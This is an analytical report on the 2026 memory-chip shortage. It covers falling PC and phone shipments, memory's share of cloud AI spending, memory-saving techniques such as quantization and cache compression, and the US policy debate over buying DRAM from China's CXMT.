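The shipment figures count deliveries to shops and businesses, so they exaggerate the fall in purchases. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that PC makers and sellers had built up stocks before prices rose, which reduced later deliveries. Shoppers also bought early to avoid the increases, which helped HP's consumer shipments grow by 14% in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Those shipments fell by 31% in the quarter that ended in October.

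Buyers also get less for their money. IDC expected basic PCs to come with less memory and smaller drives, according to iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*. This is awkward for PC makers, which are promoting "AI PCs" that can run language models without the cloud and work better with more memory. Such PCs made up nearly 60% of HP's shipments in its latest quarter. The shortage has affected tablets less because memory is a smaller part of their cost, according to IDC (2026).

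### Which companies coped best

Apple has come through the shortage almost unharmed. It secured its memory early and sells few cheap phones. IDC's December figures imply that it will ship about 254 million iPhones in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025, while shipments of Android phones fall by 21.4%. Samsung, which makes its own memory, has gained market share too. So has Huawei, which held or cut its prices while its Chinese rivals raised theirs.

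The shortage has hurt even some of the world's largest phone brands. Shipments from Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo were falling faster by the third quarter because these brands depend on cheaper phones. IDC expects some smaller Android brands to leave the market. Companies can't always get enough memory by paying more. Cristiano Amon, the head of the phone chip company Qualcomm, said in early 2026 that the problem was availability as well as price. By August, even Apple and Samsung were reportedly considering Chinese memory (Liang, 2026, *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments*).

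The largest PC makers did no better than the rest in the third quarter. The top three shipped 11.6 million fewer PCs than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* (2026). That is nearly three-quarters of the fall of about 16 million that Gartner's figures imply for the whole market, although these companies usually sell only about 60% of PCs. One possible reason is that they had been better able to build up stocks earlier in the year. Apple again did well, gaining 1.7 percentage points of market share, according to Free Press Journal's *Global PC Shipments Fall 22.4% To 55.4 Million In Q3 2026* (2026).

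Small hardware companies had to raise prices sooner. Framework, an American company that sells repairable laptops, raised the price of its laptop memory by 50% in December 2025. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of cheap single-board computers for hobbyists and industry, raised prices that month and again in February 2026. The increase for each board depended closely on how much memory it had. The 16 GB Raspberry Pi 5 went from $120 to $205 in about two months, while the 1 GB version stayed at $45.

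### Consoles and cars

Games consoles normally get cheaper with age, but this generation has become more expensive. Sony raised the US price of the standard PlayStation 5 from $550 to $650 in April 2026. It blamed pressures in the world economy and did not mention memory, though memory could account for the whole increase. At Counterpoint's average prices, the console's 16 GB of DRAM cost about $190 more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. Sony had also raised the price by $50 in August 2025, before the shortage began, so memory cannot explain all of the rise since launch.

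Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam, planned to launch a living-room games computer called the Steam Machine in early 2026. In February it said the shortage of memory and storage had forced it to reconsider the price and launch date. Console makers are badly placed in a shortage because they often sell hardware at little or no profit and earn their money from games. They also cannot reduce the memory, since existing games need all of it.

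For carmakers, getting memory matters much more than what it costs. If a $30,000 car contains 16 GB of DRAM, the same $190 is about 0.6% of its price. But a carmaker cannot deliver a car whose dashboard computer or driver-assistance system lacks a chip. Cars also use older types of memory, which the big memory makers are abandoning, and carmakers need a long time to test and approve replacements. The leading carmakers were among the roughly 100 large buyers that could still secure memory in March 2026. Smaller suppliers of car electronics probably had more trouble getting it.

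### How much of this is due to memory?

Weak demand cannot be the main cause of the fall in phone shipments, because phone makers usually respond to weak demand by cutting prices to sell their stock. In 2026 prices rose by more than a quarter while shipments fell, and total spending on phones went up, as happens when a product becomes more expensive to make.

Several other causes have made the decline worse, and some of them can be measured at least roughly:

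- **Apple's launch dates.** Apple moved its next basic iPhone from late 2026 to early 2027, which IDC at first expected to reduce iPhone shipments by 4.2%. That is about 10 million phones, or 0.8% of the world market. It would account for most of the 0.9% fall in IDC's first forecast, but very little of the 14% fall it expects now.
- **The end of Windows 10.** Many companies replaced old PCs to move to Windows 11. Parkhill said in November that this was mostly over, so PC sales would probably have weakened in late 2026 even with cheap memory.
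- **War and the economy.** IDC said in May that the war between the United States and Iran had raised oil and transport costs for phone makers, though it still called memory the dominant cause. It has also blamed inflation and unstable currencies for weaker PC and tablet sales. In October, IDC warned that worsening economic conditions could make the outlook for PCs worse still, according to Washenko (2026), in *IDC*.
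- **Tariffs.** These helped HP in its latest quarter. A refund of American tariffs supplied 15 cents of its adjusted earnings of 83 cents a share. Without it, earnings would have been 68 cents, compared with 93 cents a year earlier, so the refund hid part of the damage from memory costs.

IDC's forecasts do not divide the decline among these causes. But the launch date affects only Apple, and the Windows upgrade affects only PCs. The steep falls have come in both phones and PCs, and they are worst where memory is the largest part of the cost.

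### The effect on inflation

Higher device prices probably add a few tenths of a percentage point to consumer price inflation worldwide. Based on IDC's December figures, spending on phones would be about $640 billion in 2026, or roughly 1% of the $60 trillion or more that households worldwide spend in a year. If the same phone costs 20% more, that adds about 0.2 percentage points to inflation. A 20% rise in PC prices would add at most another 0.1 points, and probably less, because businesses buy many PCs.

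This would raise the inflation rate for only about a year, unless device prices kept rising.

Statistics offices try to compare the same product over time, so they do not count it as inflation when a buyer chooses a better phone. That choice does raise the average selling price, which would therefore be the wrong figure for estimating the effect on inflation. The offices also try to adjust for quality, so a laptop that costs the same but has half the memory should count as a price increase. In countries where phones make up 3% of household spending, a 20% rise in phone prices would add 0.6 percentage points to inflation.

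## What does expensive memory do to the AI build-out?

Memory accounts for about 30–50% of the largest cloud companies' spending on data centres and equipment in 2026, depending on the estimate, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024. The companies are still adding computing power quickly, and a shortage of processors limits them at least as much as memory does. But part of their record spending goes to higher prices rather than more computers, and Nvidia has reportedly begun to put less memory in its systems.

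### The share of cloud spending that goes on memory

On 25 August 2026, TrendForce estimated that DRAM and NAND flash would account for 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Capital spending is money for things that last several years, such as servers and buildings. TrendForce expected their total capital spending to grow by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

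If total spending in 2026 is 100, 47 goes to memory and 53 to everything else. In 2027 the total is 150, with 102 going to memory and 48 to everything else. The companies would spend 50% more overall but 9% less on processors, networking, buildings and power equipment. This result is sensitive to small errors in memory's share of 2027 spending. If that share were 65% instead of 68%, spending on everything else would be unchanged.

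The chip research firm SemiAnalysis published a much lower estimate on 3 April, putting memory at about 30% of spending in 2026 and expecting a higher share in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected*, which relies on SemiAnalysis, gives 36% for 2027. J.P. Morgan's analysts expect 52% in 2026 and 73% in 2027, according to *The Memory Feedback Loop* by the newsletter writer pequityresearch.

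The last column of the table applies TrendForce's 50% growth in total spending to all three estimates.

| Estimate | Memory's share in 2026 | Memory's share in 2027 | Money left for everything else in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis, as cited by Deloitte | 30% | 36% | Up 37% |
| TrendForce | 47% | 68% | Down 9% |
| J.P. Morgan, as cited by pequityresearch | 52% | 73% | Down 16% |

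### Why the estimates are so far apart

Timing explains some of the gap. In April, SemiAnalysis expected DRAM prices to "more than double" in 2026, while by August TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise by about 270%. If memory costs 30 out of a total of 100 and its price turns out 50% higher than assumed, it would cost 45 out of 115, or 39%. Later price rises could therefore account for about half of the difference between 30% and 47%.

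Analysts may also differ in how they count the memory inside Nvidia's systems. A cloud company that buys a rack of AI chips pays one price for the whole rack, including Nvidia's profit. An analyst could count the memory in it at the price Nvidia paid, at the market price, or not at all. The choice matters because Nvidia pays far less for DRAM than the cloud companies do, according to SemiAnalysis. Amazon, by contrast, directly buys the HBM for its own AI chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, so the same kind of memory appears in its accounts as a memory purchase. TrendForce does not explain in its announcement how it counts either kind of purchase.

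Nvidia's racks are unlikely to be the reason the average rises to 47%. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026) collects several analysts' estimates for a rack of 72 Rubin chips. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that a rack could cost as much as $9.1 million and that HBM4 will reach $53 per gigabyte by 2027, which makes the rack's 20.7 TB of HBM worth about $1.1 million. GF Securities, a Chinese broker, put the LPDDR memory at $1.2 million. Together, the HBM and LPDDR would account for about a quarter of the $9.1 million price. The true share may be lower still, because the same article puts all memory at about $600,000 (29% of a $2.1 million bill for components), which is half of GF's figure for the LPDDR alone.

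For the average to reach 47%, memory would have to make up most of the rest of the budget. In ordinary servers, it may well do so. At the September 2026 contract price of $48 for a 16 Gb chip, 1.5 TB of DDR5 costs $36,000, quite possibly more than everything else in the server combined.

TrendForce's figure for 2026 is fairly consistent with forecast world memory sales. DRAMeXchange reports a TrendForce estimate that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend more than $886.7 billion in 2026. If the 47% refers to the same nine, they are spending about $417 billion on memory. J.P. Morgan expects the whole memory market to be worth $971 billion, according to a blog summary, *J.P. Morgan Report for Global Memory (DRAM, NAND)*, so the nine would account for 43% of it. That share is high but believable, since data centres take more than half of the world's DRAM.

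TrendForce's forecast of 68% for 2027 is harder to accept. It comes to about $900 billion, nearly as much as the whole world is expected to spend on memory in 2026. Cloud companies would have to spend 117% more on memory, but TrendForce expects the supply of HBM and server DRAM to grow by only 27%, so the average price they pay would have to rise by about 71%.

Most of that increase would have to come from HBM. If server DDR5 stayed throughout 2027 at the price forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, its average price would be only 21% higher than in 2026. HBM has more room to rise. A TrendForce table in Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) shows flat HBM4 contract prices from the second quarter of 2026 onwards, and TrendForce thinks HBM prices could rise by 70–140% in 2027.

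An increase of that size is plausible. Bernstein's $53 implies an HBM4 price of $22–31 per gigabyte in 2026, while DDR5 chips cost $24. HBM needs three to four times as much silicon per gigabyte, so memory makers probably earn much more from a wafer of DDR5 and have good reason to raise HBM prices.

But even with a 140% increase, HBM would need to have been over 40% of cloud companies' memory spending in 2026 to raise the average by 71%, and it was probably nearer 15%. In *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Somala estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips used $32 billion of HBM in 2025, and HBM revenue has roughly doubled since. The 68% forecast could still prove right if cloud companies' purchases of HBM grow much faster than 27%. J.P. Morgan seems to expect something like that, since it forecasts that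 HBM will make up 43% of the value of all DRAM by 2027. But TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of memory revenue for 2027, so its 68% is probably too high as well.

### What the cloud companies report

None of these companies publishes its total spending on memory, but some of their figures narrow the possible range. On its April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said it would invest roughly $190 billion in the calendar year, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices. The $25 billion is the added cost of all components, so it does not show Microsoft's total spending on memory.

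If memory caused all of the $25 billion in extra cost and its price had doubled, Microsoft would be spending about $50 billion on memory, or 26% of the total. If the price had tripled, it would be spending about $38 billion, or 20%. A memory share of 47%, or $89 billion, would mean Microsoft's memory had become only 39% more expensive. Its contracts may have kept the increase that low, or the $25 billion may include only the increase since an earlier budget. Prices also kept rising after April. Still, Microsoft's figure is closer to SemiAnalysis's estimate than to TrendForce's.

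By July, Microsoft had lowered its spending figure to $175 billion because it changed how it accounts for building leases. Its planned equipment purchases stayed the same. Such a change raises memory's share of capital spending even when memory purchases don't increase, so comparisons between companies are rough at best.

Spending by Alphabet, Google's parent, gives an upper limit on memory's share. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking and 35% on data centres (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). If memory took 47% of that spending, it would use nearly three-quarters of the server and networking money. At 68%, it would exceed all of it. Even if Alphabet bought many more servers in 2027 and kept its spending on buildings flat, so that buildings took 23% of the larger total, memory at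 68% would leave only 9% for all processors, switches and cables.

About two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter to June went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. That share rose to about three-quarters the next quarter, partly because of memory and storage costs, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

For 2026, a memory share of 30–40% of total spending fits these accounts better than 47% does, although world memory sales fit 47%. In 2027, spending on everything else is more likely to grow than shrink, but by less than total spending does.

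### Is memory what limits AI?

In 2024 and 2025, the most common limit on new AI computing was electricity for data centres. By spring 2026 it was chips, with processors and memory in particularly short supply, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. SemiAnalysis likewise argues in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the cloud companies would spend even more if factories could make enough processors and memory.

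Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors. The production lines for Nvidia's Rubin and Google's newest AI chips were about 70% full in early 2025, but since late 2025 they have run at or above their planned capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced chips was about three times what it could produce. In April 2026, he did not expect supply to catch up before 2027.

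An AI system needs both processors and memory, so a company that is short of one cannot make up for it with more of the other. Opinions differ on which is scarcer. SemiAnalysis counts TSMC's production lines among the biggest constraints. Sanjeev Rana, who heads Korean research at the broker CLSA and covers the shares of Samsung and SK hynix, called memory the key bottleneck (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to benefit further from AI memory bottleneck*). CSIS says more cautiously that memory may become as important as processors.

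The tightest limit also varies from company to company. Microsoft was still most worried about energy in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity, a delay that more memory would not have fixed.

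Expensive memory also slows the build-out by using up money. Suppose a company spends 30% of a fixed budget on memory after the price has tripled. At the old price, the same memory would have taken 10% of the budget, and the company could have bought 25% more of everything. If memory's share were 47%, the company could have bought about 45% more at the old price. These figures are upper limits, because TSMC could not have made that many more processors.

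The cloud companies have so far met the higher prices by spending more. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. But the cash they had left after that spending fell 70%, to $62 billion over the previous twelve months, and was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, some 37% more than in 2026, but TrendForce assumes faster growth. Much of the money is already promised. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) reports that large technology companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to future purchases by August.

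AI computing has kept growing despite the shortage. CNAS estimates that the output of AI computing power is growing more than threefold a year. It is much harder to say how much faster AI itself would have improved with cheap memory. Companies that run short of computing power can do less research, train smaller models or limit their customers' use. CNAS's clearest example is Anthropic, which tightened the usage limits on its Claude models at peak hours. The shortage probably restricts how many people can use the best models more than how good those models are.

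### Using fewer bits

Operators can fit more work into the same memory by storing numbers less precisely. Rounding each weight from the usual 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 GB to about 35 GB. The scaling factors that restore each group of numbers to its proper range add a little to that. Newer AI chips such as Nvidia's B200 can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, so the model often runs faster too. If the rounding is too coarse, the model's answers get worse.

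The key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results of each conversation, can be compressed too. In March 2026, Google publicised a method called TurboQuant, which it said made the cache at least six times smaller. Each key or value is a list of numbers, and a few may be much larger than the rest, which makes the list hard to round accurately. TurboQuant first applies a random rotation, which spreads the information evenly across the list, and then rounds every number to one of a few preset levels. A further step uses one bit per number to correct errors that would otherwise distort the comparison between tokens. The model does not need to be retrained.

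Google's researchers tested it on small open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, the model averaged about 50.1 points with both the normal 16-bit cache and one that used 3.5 bits per number, which is about 4.6 times smaller. With 2.5 bits, which makes the cache 6.4 times smaller, it scored 49.4. Many operators already store the cache in 8 bits, so they would gain only half as much. The tests are also weak evidence of how well the method would work on the largest commercial models, especially in tasks where an agent works for hours and small errors can build up.

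The table shows how these savings would affect a B200 with 192 GB of HBM running a 70-billion-weight model. Each conversation is 8,000 tokens long.

| Method | Weights | Cache per conversation | Conversations that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits throughout | 140 GB | 2.6 GB | 19 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 35 GB | 2.6 GB | 59 |
| Cache six times smaller | 140 GB | 0.4 GB | 119 |
| Both | 35 GB | 0.4 GB | 359 |

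Making the cache six times smaller would reduce total memory use by only 22%, from 190 GB to 148 GB, if the operator kept serving 19 conversations, because the weights still take up 140 GB. The saving per customer is much larger if the operator uses the freed space to serve more customers. In practice, the chip would run out of calculating speed before it reached some of the numbers in the table.

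### Smaller configurations and shared memory

Nvidia has reportedly halved the LPDDR memory attached to the server processors in its Vera Rubin racks, from about 55 TB to 28 TB per rack. GF Securities estimates that this cuts the cost of that memory from $1.2 million to about $586,000 per rack. The HBM on the AI chips stays the same.

Rana argued in June that AI companies, unlike phone makers, cannot cut memory without badly hurting performance. Nvidia's change suggests this is true of HBM but less so of the memory around it. Cloud companies may also fit less DRAM in ordinary servers. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* lists server module capacity as a factor that could change demand in 2027.

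TrendForce also mentions future AI chips with less HBM and chips with a model built into their circuits. Chips with a built-in model would not have to fetch the weights from separate memory. But their owners would have to buy new chips to switch to a better model, which is a serious drawback when models go out of date within months.

Sharing memory between servers reduces waste. Normally each server has its own DRAM, and when customers have rented all of its processors, any leftover memory sits idle. A newer type of connection, Compute Express Link (CXL), lets several servers draw on a common pool, though it is too slow to replace HBM. Microsoft researchers designed such a system, Pond, and estimated in 2023 that it would cut DRAM costs by 7% while keeping performance within 1–5% of normal. The saving is modest but worth far more at 2026 prices.

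Other pools hold key-value caches, which let a model reuse earlier work. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi chatbot, reported in 2024 that its Mooncake system let Kimi handle 75% more requests by using spare DRAM and SSDs in the same cluster. This method saves processor time and HBM but uses more of other kinds of memory. TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026) lists moving caches out of HBM among the main sources of new memory demand.

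### Why saving memory may not reduce demand

Using memory more efficiently could increase total demand for it. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became cheap enough for new uses. Similarly, if each AI conversation needed half as much memory but people had more than twice as many conversations, total memory use would rise.

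Whether that happens depends on how strongly demand for AI responds to its cost. Take a task whose only cost is memory. If the amount it needs halves and the elasticity of demand is 0.15, people run about 11% more tasks and total memory use falls by 45%. Total use rises only if the elasticity is above 1. Demand is unlikely to be that elastic within a few months, but over several years cheaper AI could make many new uses worthwhile, such as agents that work all day. CNAS says greater efficiency has not reduced total demand for computing power so far.

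During a shortage, using less memory in each machine does little to reduce total purchases, even if demand is not very elastic, because customers are waiting for whatever becomes free. TrendForce expected Nvidia to receive only about 60% of the LPDDR it wanted for its racks. With half as much in each rack, Nvidia needs only 50% of the original amount, so it can build every rack it planned and still have some left. It would have little reason to buy less than the full 60%. TrendForce thinks the aim of the reduction is to make more processors.

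Compression is therefore more likely to increase the amount of AI computing than to make laptops cheaper soon. It could affect prices more once supply catches up, because buyers would then need less memory for the same work.

### AI prices and smaller laboratories

Memory has raised the cost of AI hardware. SemiAnalysis expected prices for Nvidia's B200 servers to rise by up to 20% by the end of 2026, largely because of memory. Deloitte, citing Epoch AI, says servers account for about 60% of the cost of a large AI data centre, so a 20% rise in server prices would make the whole data centre about 12% more expensive.

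That is small compared with the savings companies expect from better software and models. Meta told investors in October that it expected to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. A 12% rise in hardware costs would barely slow a fall in costs that steep, so AI services of a given quality can keep getting cheaper. Customers may still pay more in total if they choose newer models or use them more.

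Rental prices are under more pressure. Renting an Nvidia H100 cost more in spring 2026 than several years earlier, although the price of an ageing chip normally falls. CNAS attributes this to the general shortage of AI chips, and the rental price doesn't show how much of the increase is due to memory. Microsoft also began charging for its GitHub Copilot coding assistant by usage in June, but it said it wanted the price to match usage and value, and did not mention memory.

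Companies that buy less hardware tend to get worse terms. Even AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, pays more for DRAM than Nvidia does, according to SemiAnalysis, and its chips generally contain more memory. A start-up or university has less bargaining power than either.

CNAS warns that rising costs could price academic researchers out of computing power, though it does not give figures for cancelled or delayed projects. It wants Congress to increase funding for the National AI Research Resource, which provides computing power to American researchers. The programme received $30 million for the 2026 financial year, about one dollar for every $23,000 that the largest cloud companies planned to invest.

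The DDR5 chips for a server with 2 TB of memory cost about $8,700 at the October 2025 contract price and $48,000 at the September 2026 contract price. Universities that buy their own servers usually pay more than the contract price, and a research grant awarded in 2025 would not have allowed for the increase.

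## Why is scarce memory argued to be a national security problem?

Weapons, telephone networks and AI systems all need memory, and nearly all of it comes from a few companies with factories in East Asia. A more immediate worry is that American companies that cannot get enough from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have started looking at Chinese suppliers. Most of the argument in Washington is about one of these suppliers, CXMT.

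### Akhter's case against CXMT

*The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) makes a detailed case against buying from CXMT, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. War on the Rocks, an American online magazine about defence, published the article on 13 August 2026, when Apple, Dell and HP were evaluating CXMT's memory. Akhter wants the US government to add CXMT to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face export controls.

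Akhter, a data centre lawyer at Microsoft and a military lawyer in the US Army Reserve, writes in a personal capacity. Akhter acknowledges that Microsoft, which buys a great deal of memory, would benefit from the additional factories the article calls for in allied countries, but points out that excluding CXMT would leave buyers with one fewer supplier in the near term.

Akhter worries that Western customers would help CXMT outlast its rivals in the next slump, a concern that does not depend on hidden flaws in the chips. In 1995, ten companies had about 80% of the DRAM market. Prices later fell below cost, and companies that could not absorb the losses dropped out. CXMT has a more patient backer in the city of Hefei, which funded it when private investors would not, and it survived years of losses, including $1.2 billion in 2024. State-owned shareholders held over 35% of CXMT before its planned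 stock market listing in Shanghai, according to a letter from a group of senators in *Sen. Banks, Democratic Leader Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

Apple's approval would also improve CXMT's reputation, because Apple tests components strictly and other buyers pay attention to its choices. Citi's analysts called Apple's interest alone "a strong validation of CXMT's product reliability". Akhter expects the extra business to speed up CXMT's work on HBM.

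Akhter also cites Apple's history in China. By 2015, the company was investing $55 billion a year in its supply chain there, and it has since found it hard to move production to India and Vietnam. In 2024, Chinese regulators ordered Apple to remove Western messaging apps from its Chinese app store, and Apple complied the same day. Akhter fears that buying memory from CXMT would give Beijing more influence of this kind.

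The shortage has already given CXMT much of the money that Akhter worries about. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue was more than eight times that of a year earlier, and it made a profit of 33 billion yuan (about $4.7 billion), enough to cover nearly four years of losses at the 2024 rate. Apple's orders would add little to CXMT's profit as long as it can sell everything it makes.

Apple's approval could matter more, because it would still help a supplier when memory is plentiful again. A supplier that has already passed a large customer's tests can compete for that customer's orders in a slump, while an untested one may struggle to find buyers.

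Two of Akhter's examples show that state money does not guarantee a company's survival. Germany repeatedly aided Qimonda, and Japan put ¥30 billion of public money into Elpida, yet both companies failed. China may be more persistent, since it has supported CXMT for about a decade.

Akhter also predicts that CXMT "will dictate the pricing floor" in the next downturn, but CXMT is too small to do that. Suppose the industry has to cut output by 10% to stop prices falling, and CXMT, with a tenth of output, refuses to cut. The other makers would have to cut theirs by 11%. If CXMT had 30% of output, they would have to cut by 14%. CXMT's market share was about 7.7% in 2025, according to Akhter, and 9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint, so it would need years of further growth to have that much influence.

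CXMT is also well behind in HBM. In December 2026 it was making only small amounts of the older HBM3E, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026). Its yield was 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, so it has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many units as SK hynix to get the same number of good ones. American rules restrict sales of foreign HBM to China, which gives Chinese AI companies a strong reason to buy whatever CXMT can produce. Using more wafers for HBM will leave CXMT with less ordinary memory for customers such as Apple.

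### What a listing prohibits

Several American rules apply to Chinese memory makers, but most do not stop private companies from buying their chips. The table compares CXMT with YMTC, the Chinese flash maker.

| Rule | What it does | CXMT | YMTC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1260H list | Names companies that the Pentagon links to China's military | Listed | Listed |
| Section 5949 | Stops federal agencies from acquiring products with the companies' chips from December 2027 | Covered | Covered |
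| Licence rule for product information | Requires American companies to get a licence before sharing such information | Covered | Covered |
| Entity List | Requires a licence to supply the company with specified goods and technology | Not listed as of 12 November 2026 | Listed since December 2022 |

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* that the licence rule matters mainly for custom parts, because a chipmaker needs details of the customer's product to design them. Apple can buy standard memory from either company. Zuhair reported in *The U.S. Moves Once Again to Ban Chinese Memory* that in early 2026 the government also proposed detailed rules for the ban on federal purchases.

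The Entity List restricts what a company can obtain, so adding CXMT would threaten its supply of American machines, spare parts and software. A group of senators had already asked for this in May 2025, and for the Foreign Direct Product Rule to be applied to CXMT, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer (2025). That rule extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, which would matter to CXMT because many chipmaking machines come from Japan and the Netherlands.

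Earlier listings had different effects. Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese DRAM company, stopped production within five months of its listing in 2018. It was still starting up its first factory and relied heavily on American suppliers. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has stayed in business since Commerce listed it in December 2020. It has made an advanced 7-nanometre processor, according to the University of Navarra's *The ‘Ramaggedon’* (2026).

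YMTC also kept growing after its listing, with more help from Chinese suppliers, and by the second quarter of 2026 was the world's third-largest flash supplier. But it lost the chance to sell to Apple. Akhter writes that Apple suspended its plan to buy YMTC's chips after the listing, but the senators say Apple changed its mind after scrutiny from Congress. Press reports at the time dated Apple's decision to October 2022, two months before the listing. This supports the senators' account and shows that political pressure can stop a purchase the law allows.

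CXMT is more like SMIC and YMTC than Fujian Jinhua, because it has working factories and large profits. Adding it to the Entity List would probably slow its growth but not shut it down.

Akhter does not discuss what that would do to the shortage. If CXMT makes a tenth of the world's DRAM and loses a tenth of its output, world supply falls by 1%. That would raise prices by about 7% if the elasticity of demand is 0.15, or by about 2% if it is 0.5. Prices would rise even if CXMT sold only in China, because its customers would try to buy the missing chips from other makers.

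### Does CXMT have any memory to spare?

According to Akhter, CXMT has already committed all its output to customers in China and cannot offer immediate relief. Zafar (2026), in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse*, reported in June that Chinese phone makers would come first even if Washington approved Apple's plan to buy from CXMT. Sohail (2026), in *Apple Sourcing iPhone 18 DRAM From CXMT Won’t Fix Supply*, cites an analyst who thought the main benefit to Apple would be a lower risk of running short.

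If this is right, it weakens Apple's case. Each chip Apple bought from CXMT would leave a Chinese company looking for one elsewhere, so the total supply of memory would not increase. But the danger would also be less immediate, because American companies cannot quickly become dependent on a supplier with no spare chips, and Apple's orders would mostly replace CXMT's existing sales.

The claim is more convincing for 2026 than for later years because CXMT is expanding. *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (Wang, 2026) describes the company as trying to use the shortage to grow overseas. CXMT could promise Apple some of its future output even if it has sold everything it makes now.

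CXMT's chips may not be cheap either. The senators write that its prices are in some cases higher than its rivals' and that it has recently raised prices for existing customers. It is therefore not undercutting the big three now, although it might in a slump.

### The case for allowing the purchases

Apple argues that Chinese memory could ease the shortage for makers of ordinary consumer devices, according to CSIS. Sabih Khan, Apple's chief operating officer, told The Wall Street Journal that "we have to look at all options", including more American production by existing suppliers. CSIS reports that some independent experts also think the government should seriously consider allowing limited use of Chinese chips. Nine industry associations have asked the government to address regulatory barriers that limit global supply. Those barriers could include the restrictions on Chinese memory.

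*Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who go further and say American blacklists have become "self-imposed shackles" on American industry. The newspaper reflects Beijing's interests, but Apple had just raised some of its prices and blamed the cost of memory.

A ban on buying from CXMT would probably raise prices very little at first, because CXMT has so little memory to spare. It could raise them more as CXMT grew, because buyers could not credibly threaten to switch to CXMT when negotiating prices with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

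Retaliation is another risk. In 2023, Beijing banned operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on China, responded by calling for trade curbs on CXMT (Reuters, *US lawmaker demands action against Chinese chip firm CXMT after Micron*). China also dominates the supply of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which chipmakers and their suppliers need, and has restricted exports of them before.

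Akhter replies that Beijing acts in its own interests, whatever Washington does. The Micron ban is a poor example of this, because Akhter also says that many people saw it as retaliation for American export controls. If they were right, American decisions do affect what Beijing does.

### From Apple's request to CXMT's lawsuit

*Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report in June 2026 about Apple's lobbying. Apple wanted an assurance that the government would not later add CXMT to the Entity List, since a listing could disrupt Apple's supply.

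On 14 July, two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat George Whitesides, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to oppose this. Moolenaar chairs the House committee on China. Their recommendations appear in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026):

- Commerce should tighten the restrictions on YMTC and speed up a formal review of CXMT for the Entity List.
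- The government should ban American companies from buying either company's memory for AI systems, data centres, federal computers or critical infrastructure.
- The United States should work with South Korea, Japan and the European Union to keep the two companies out of allied supply chains.

The proposed purchase ban does not mention consumer devices, so it would not by itself stop Apple from using CXMT's chips in iPhones.

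In a letter of 30 July to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, Republican Jim Banks, Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and other senators asked Apple to promise not to use CXMT or YMTC memory in any product anywhere. They doubted that Apple would use the chips only in China, because once the chips had passed its tests, Apple could extend their use worldwide with a single decision.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 August that Apple was testing CXMT chips for several devices and had held early talks about using them in products for the Chinese market. Apple might have to redesign parts of those products to use standard chips, according to *Apple tests CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks amid shortage* (2026). On 14 August, Lutnick said the administration was "not in favor of that" and had told Apple so. But Stanciuc points out that Lutnick has no rule he can use to enforce this view.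 Khan said memory needs little customisation, so Apple may never have to apply for a licence.

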